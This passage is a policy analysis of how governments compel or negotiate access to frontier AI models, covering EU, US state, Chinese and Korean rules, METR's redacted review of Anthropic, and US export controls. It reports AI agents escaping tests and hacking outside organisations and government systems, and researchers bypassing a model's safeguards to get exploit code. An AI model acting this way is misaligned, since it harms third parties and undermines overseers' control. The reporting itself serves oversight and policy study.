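The company must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more computing power when it runs. This requirement makes sense for hacking capabilities, since AISI found that a larger token limit alone could turn failures into successes. But the company decides what counts as material. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. The company judges each change too small to report, but by March the system may be able to do much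 more than the assessment found.

### The power to demand information and test the model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documentation and any other information it needs to check that a developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information.

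If a developer's answers aren't enough, *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In that case it doesn't need to suspect that the developer has broken a rule, so it can examine a dangerous model even when the developer has complied with the Act.

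The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may also get to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer must remove technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention reduced-safeguard versions. But according to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often use helpful-only models internally, so a request for employee-level access should cover those too.

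The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the testers' activity, which keeps the test questions confidential. The public terms of CAISI's agreements do not give CAISI this power.

A developer that refuses information or access, or gives misleading answers, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. Negligence is enough for a fine under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*.

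Fining a developer takes time, because it gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can order a developer to keep a model off the market if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

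None of this lets officials enter a developer's office in San Francisco and copy a model's weights. If the developer would rather pay a fine or leave the EU market than hand over the model, the Commission does not get it. The power works because Europe is a large market that few developers want to lose.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use formal powers if those fail. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team to make full use of weights and source code from several companies at once.

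The first formal requests for information went out within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

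Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) summarised that report without independently verifying it. According to this summary, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the report is accurate, this is a good example of what a statutory power adds, because a British official in the same position could only have asked again.

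These accounts describe demands for information, and none mentions the Commission running a model itself to evaluate it. The demands concern how the companies contain their models more than how well the models could attack someone, though a company can hardly explain its containment without revealing something about what its models can do.

OpenAI has already failed once to report an incident that the Act required it to report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged the missing report. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. At the time, the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report an incident.

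### Does a model withheld from Europe escape the Act?

Suppose an American developer trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, uses it in its Californian offices and lets a few American companies try it, but offers it to nobody in Europe. The developer has a good argument that the EU AI Act doesn't apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The power to withdraw or recall a model also doesn't help if the model was never on sale.

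The argument weakens if the company uses the model inside the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Kwon and Casper argue that most models in serious internal use would come under the Act this way, since real work usually requires connecting a model to tools and company systems. A developer whose engineers use the model in Dublin therefore has a weaker argument than one that keeps it in California.

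Sharing the model with selected partners could have the same effect. The Act counts free supply as well as sales, if it is part of commercial activity. Giving one European bank access so it can find flaws in its own software might be enough.

It is less clear whether the Act applies when someone uses a model from outside Europe to break into European computers. The Act covers some AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but CMS doubts whether this extends to a model that is blocked in Europe and used to attack targets there. For Mythos Preview, the firm thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exception for research and testing.

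The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the developer retires the model. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports this reading, because under it developers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

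Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a product enters the market. The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, since the duties can then cover its earlier development. For a model that never enters the European market, the developer probably has the better argument, though the EU's courts have not yet decided.

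A developer that sells its other models in Europe might still cooperate to stay on good terms with its regulator. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that once the Commission's powers took effect, it would get access to Mythos if needed (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission may have been counting on this kind of cooperation.

### California and New York

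California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's law, it deals explicitly with models that a company uses only internally.

Every quarter, these large developers must send the state a confidential summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal models, even those they never release. The risks include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a model evading human control.

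California officials learn much less from the summary than they would from a test. Kwon and Casper note that the law requires summaries, not the underlying evaluation data, and gives the state no way to verify them. Officials might read that a developer considers the cyber risk from its new model well controlled, without learning that the model completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. The law also requires a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but doesn't define "extensively". A company whose staff gradually use a model for more work can therefore choose when that review is due.

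SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. For an unreleased model, an employee may be the only person who can tell officials that the company's summary is wrong.

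A developer must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so giving Mythos Preview to Anthropic's Glasswing partners would probably count, even though the public couldn't use it. Californian law is clearer on this point than EU law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has rules on internal use nearly identical to SB 53's. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Large developers must register before doing any of these, and renew every two years. The state therefore learns which companies the law covers, but not which models they have.

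California can pass the reports to the federal government, which gives federal officials a second source when a developer declines to cooperate with them directly. Kwon and Casper don't list foreign governments among the recipients. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". Neither state's law gives officials a right to test a model.

### China and South Korea

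China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. During an inspection, the company must also give officials technical help and, if they ask, explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

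These powers are broad, but they are mainly meant to control what chatbots tell people. They also don't apply to a company that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public in China. A hacking model used only internally would therefore fall outside the filing rules, as it might the EU's Act. The Chinese government may have informal ways to get what it wants from a domestic company, but outsiders can't learn about those from the measures.

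Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If someone uses an AI model to find a flaw in a Chinese router and tells the manufacturer, the ministry should hear about it within two days. American companies can choose whether to report flaws to the government through GOLD EAGLE.

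South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can also demand documents and inspect companies. Enforcement is weak so far, because fines can't exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government planned not to impose them for at least the first year.

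### When a regulator needs the information before it may ask for it

A regulator normally first establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information about it, checks whether the company is complying and enforces the rules if it isn't. Kwon and Casper argue that this order doesn't work for models used internally. To show that the law applies, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into training the model, what the model can do and whether staff already use it for real work. The company has that information, but the regulator can't compel the company to hand it over until it has shown that the law applies.

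Officials can find out much of this about a public product by reading reviews, talking to customers or buying access. Outsiders can see little evidence of an internal model. A company could run one for years, and the regulator might learn of it only from a whistleblower, an accident or an eventual release.

The argument is weaker for identifying companies than for learning about each model. Regulators already know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, and New York's register should catch less famous developers. But a registered company can answer every letter from regulators and still not mention a new internal system they haven't asked about.

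The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of an advanced model while they are still working on it. The Commission can also question a company about the models it already sells, and may learn about others from the answers. But a developer might not notify the Commission of a model it believes will never come under the Act. The Commission would then have to find out about the model some other way before it could dispute that view.

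Incident reports can reveal a hidden model, but often only after something has gone wrong. That may be too late for offensive capabilities, because a government wants to know that a model can break into a power company before anyone uses it to do so.

### The American order of 2023

The United States once had a reporting duty that avoided much of this problem. In October 2023, President Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), an order that required companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, to report regularly to the federal government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

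Developers covered by the order had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it, and state who owned and possessed the model weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its dangers. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, the order specifically required results on whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, help with biological weapons, or copy itself.

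The initial threshold was 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order applied even to models with safeguards, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting an ability by training the model to refuse.

Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 calculations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for a reportable model in about 12 days. If a company declared a large cluster but no large model, officials would have known to ask what the cluster was for. Companies had to report a model once they planned to train it, so officials didn't have to discover it first.

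The order required companies to report the results of tests they had run, but gave the government no right to test the models itself. Its threshold was based on computing power, so it could also miss a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government went back to getting this information by agreement with developers.

### What the new American proposals would add

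Members of Congress have proposed different ways to give federal officials access to AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. On paper, that is close to what the EU can demand. But according to Kwon and Casper, the bill would enforce these requests by banning developers from releasing a model without complying. A company that kept the model under its own control would break the law by refusing a request, but the ban wouldn't stop it from continuing to use the model.

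Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty suits a refusal to provide information because it grows for as long as the company refuses. Thirty days of refusal could cost $7.5 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. That is still little for a leading developer, and far less than the EU could impose. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

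Anthropic's draft of an AI bill leaked that autumn, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan to put evaluators inside the laboratories. Of these proposals, Amodei's deals most directly with the circularity that Kwon and Casper describe. An evaluator who works at the company every day can notice an unannounced model, which an official in Washington would have to know about before requesting its weights. Kwon and Casper point to a precedent in nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

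If the company could keep an evaluator away from its newest model, the evaluator would have the same problem as an outside regulator. An evaluator with full access would need a clear rule on which findings to pass to the government and which agencies could use them.

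## Where does voluntary disclosure fall short?

Current laws cover only part of what governments want to know, so officials in Washington and London still depend mainly on what developers agree to show them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated a frontier safety framework during 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. At that point, the EU had not begun to enforce its AI Act, and most risk management was still voluntary.

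### The developer sets the terms

Developers usually show outsiders private information under a contract written for a single project, and the public rarely sees the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

Voluntary disclosure can leave outside testers with too little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to rule much out. Charnock and colleagues, who give this example, also want testers to keep access to a model after its successor appears. Nobody can repeat a test on a model that the company has switched off, and a developer has less freedom to choose which runs to report when it knows others can repeat its tests.

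Publication terms vary even between projects with the same evaluator. On 20 October the non-profit METR published a short review of how Anthropic assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's argument but not the facts behind it. Sixteen days later METR published a much deeper assessment, and this time Anthropic used its right to redact.

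### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deeper assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D), not how well the company's models can carry out attacks. It is still the best recent example of what a willing developer will show a trusted expert, and of how little of that reaches anyone else.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment and space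 in its offices, an arrangement described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when Anthropic made particular models available to most of its employees. Those dates matter because a company can use a model internally for some time before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

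Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. This arrangement is almost the reverse of a typical government test, in which officials can query the model but see few of the company's records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The evidence that outsiders can examine comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything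 from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that figure was.

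### What Anthropic redacted, and why

The published benchmarks alone would support a wide range of conclusions, so the other evidence matters a great deal. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not describe certain key measurements, its estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

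Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, because a document explaining how one company doubled its pace would help every competitor, including the less careful ones. But the same explanation is convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect, and readers can't tell how often Anthropic's safety and commercial interests diverged. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

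The contract did include one useful protection, METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what information is missing, which they don't when AISI publishes nothing about a model.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions on the company's behalf but said Anthropic could not provide the missing information. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

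Byrne (2026), in a reply also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that the company might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. He is right that publishing the material and sharing it confidentially are different requests. Brundage and colleagues propose the same division for audits, with a redacted version for the public and the full one for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A committee of MPs may keep trade secrets less securely than a specialist regulator would, but Anthropic didn't make that argument in its letter.

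### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

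No one can measure research speed precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. The public version left out the company's doubt about which side of the line it was on, and so understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

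Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far.

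### What carries over to offensive capabilities

METR's staff saw the evidence that was redacted from its published report, and a government institute with the same access would see it too. A parliament, an allied state or a power company would see only the redacted version, as METR's readers did, and would have to decide how far to trust the institute. A public report on offensive capabilities would probably leave out at least as much, and with better reason, because the most convincing evidence that a model can break into a widely used program is a working exploit.

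The gap between public and private wording also matters when officials judge a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Suppose a company writes that its new model "does not yet reliably" complete an attack on a corporate network. An official who reads only this sentence can't tell whether the model succeeded once in a hundred attempts or four times in ten.

If METR is right about the pace of progress, slow disclosure is also becoming a bigger problem. METR's review of the 15 July models came out about 16 weeks after that date. At twice the old rate, a company makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. A government that receives information after a fixed delay therefore falls further behind, even if the developer is as open as before.

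The estimate is harder to apply to cyber skill because it concerns the company's general progress on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. Many cyber tasks fit this description, since a tester can check whether an exploit works, but METR's general index can't replace a direct measurement of cyber skill.

### Omissions that the recipient can't see

Officials may eventually catch a false answer, but a missing document is harder to notice. If a developer runs eleven evaluations of a model and hands over ten, those ten may be entirely accurate and still give officials no reason to suspect that an eleventh exists.

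Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating R&D. It based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found a small error in Anthropic's summary, which had counted one missing answer as a negative one. One answer matters more in a small survey, and METR also criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. It concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate.

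METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It had this evidence only because customers had been using the model for months. An outside reader assessing an unreleased model would have little except the company's report.

The February report also relied heavily on private material, such as Anthropic's internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen some of this through other projects, but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. So even a critical and well-informed reviewer was limited by the company's choices about what to disclose.

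Recipients may also be unable to check what a developer does after they leave. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how the company monitored its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this. A government that reports a weakness in a model's safeguards can test the patched version only if the developer gives it access again.

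### Consent that ends, and consent that never comes

Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion, so the cancellation is not evidence that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. But METR could do nothing about it, and a question of public interest went unanswered. Britain also had no power to object when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing.

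The possibility of losing access can affect an evaluator even if the developer never threatens to withdraw it. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Governments recruit from the same small group of experts. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was staying on as chair of a public research agency while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

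Some developers may never give access. Meta and xAI, for example, were missing from the British minister's list of companies giving AISI early access. A company may also decide that its model isn't powerful enough to need outside testing. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) says a hearing in October may ask whether companies should be allowed to make that judgement themselves.

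According to a well-known argument in economics, developers who disclose nothing shouldn't be a problem, because officials can infer from their silence that their models are dangerous. Suppose four models have danger ratings of 10, 40, 70 and 100, known only to their developers. Officials who hear nothing assume that each model has the average rating, 55. The developers of the two safest models can improve their reputations by proving that theirs score 10 and 40, so they do. The average of the remaining two is now 85, which gives the developer of the model rated 70 a reason to disclose too. Only the developer of the most dangerous model is then still silent, so everyone can tell which model it is.

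The argument depends on three conditions that often don't hold for frontier AI. Officials must know that the model exists, which they may not if the company uses it only internally. The developer must be able to prove its rating easily, without giving away secrets. And officials must treat a silent developer as though it had something to hide. The British government won't say which companies have declined to give early access, so customers and investors can't draw conclusions from a refusal. It could publish the names without any new powers over developers, and refusing would then do a company some harm.

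### Who told governments about the 2026 incidents?

In 2026, models under test entered real systems belonging to other organisations. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

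These are the dates when the public found out. It is much harder to establish when each company told a government, which government it told first, and whether it told any before the news was out. In a letter of 4 September, at least five weeks after the incident at Hugging Face, the British MP Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

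Three days later, in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister referred to incidents "reported by OpenAI, Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute itself". AISI, a government body, was running the test in its own incident, so officials could learn of the problem without relying on a company to tell them. To learn of incidents inside the companies, they generally needed a report from the developer, a complaint from the victim or a story in the press.

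A developer's reporting duties depended on where it was. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's approach. The EU and California already had statutory reporting duties, though in July the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU's. Executive Order 14409 created no general duty to report to the US federal government.

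Governments had a direct interest in prompt warnings because AI agents had accessed government systems, according to the committee's report. A security team that hears about an intrusion within a day can preserve its logs and look for other damage. A full investigation six weeks later explains more about why the model acted as it did, but it may come too late for that team. Developers could send a short warning at once and the full explanation later, and a voluntary agreement could specify both as easily as a law could.

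### The case for voluntary arrangements

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. CAISI and AISI were testing unreleased models well before the EU could enforce its rules, and developers fixed some of the flaws they found within days. Laws take longer to pass and even longer to change. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. A voluntary agreement lets governments and developers learn which tests are useful before legislators write them into law.

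People may also speak more openly when they aren't building a legal defence. METR talked to researchers who could explain what the internal figures meant, and received a private report in which Anthropic admitted that it might be above the factor of two. Lawyers might have removed that admission from a document meant for a regulator that could fine the company. METR's experience doesn't prove that compulsion would have produced less, since nobody has compared the two, but an order to hand over documents doesn't oblige a researcher to say which ones are misleading.

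Protecting secrets is another reason to let developers decide who gets access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can choose evaluators it trusts, screen them, and limit what they take away. Other industries have many ways to protect secrets without refusing access, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. These precautions take staff time, which a company may give more willingly to a project it has chosen.

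One argument for keeping disclosure voluntary is that a duty to report bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. Under President Biden's 2023 order, for example, a developer that ran fewer red-team tests would have had less to report. The EU's law reduces this problem by requiring companies to evaluate their most advanced models. But a company that only wants to comply can still test its model with few tokens and a mediocre set-up, and get a reassuringly low score, while a company that wants to know what its model can do will test it more thoroughly.

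Voluntary openness can also expose a company to scrutiny that more secretive developers avoid. After Anthropic gave METR access, it faced questions from a parliamentary committee, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A developer that had given no outsiders access would have had no redactions to defend. If the public criticises only the companies that disclose something, the others will learn to disclose nothing.

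The case for voluntary disclosure is therefore strongest for joint technical work, where the developer also wants the results. It is much weaker for information that could delay a release, help a competitor or embarrass the company. A finding that a model is dangerously good at cyberattacks could do all three.

### What compulsion would and wouldn't change

A legal right of access would mainly help against refusal. A developer covered by the law would face a penalty for declining to take part, dropping a check halfway through or excluding an institute that had criticised it. The law could also set a minimum testing period and a deadline for reporting incidents, and let officials read in confidence what the developer won't publish. Byrne's second letter asked only for this confidential access.

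A reporting requirement wouldn't have changed the wording of Anthropic's August report. The report said the factor was "not yet" two, which is literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97 and would satisfy many such requirements. To correct that wording, someone outside the company had to read the underlying figures and be free to publish a disagreement. The Commons committee was right to list the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a separate gap from the lack of legal power to access models.

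A subpoena also wouldn't settle what the hidden evidence means. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Results from tests for offensive capabilities are often just as hard to interpret. A government can't compel a company to hand over a measurement it has never made, and no company could comply with an order to disclose a model's maximum hacking ability, because nobody knows what it is.

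Compelling companies to disclose information also does little to help regulators find omissions. Regulators can demand only what they know or suspect exists, unless the law makes companies declare every model or protects employees who report a missing one. A government with a strong law but few specialists could also collect a lot of material without understanding what the models can do. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued in relation to METR's arrangement with Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

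Financial auditing suggests that companies can cooperate under a legal duty. Listed companies generally must be audited, but their accountants still spend weeks explaining the books to outsiders under strict confidentiality rules. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to borrow from this system, including a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a cooling-off period before people could move between an auditor and a company it had audited.

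## How does the United States control which foreign governments see American models?

So far, developers have mostly decided which governments see their models. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department overruled Anthropic. It used export controls, the licensing rules for goods and technology that leave the country, to cut off all foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models, including allied governments. Commerce lifted the control after 18 days. During those 18 days, OpenAI also limited a release at the White House's request.

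### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

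Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got past some of the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

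At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get an "individually-validated license", which Commerce grants case by case, before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

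The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore applied to a ministry in Paris, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed the engineer in Seattle, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention.

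### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without public consultation, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

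Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the regulation to control exports to all countries.

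American law treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the next office, that counts as an export to China, because the colleague could take it home. Lawyers call this a deemed export, which is how an export order could reach foreign nationals already in the country. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and it is doubtful that someone who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer has received either.

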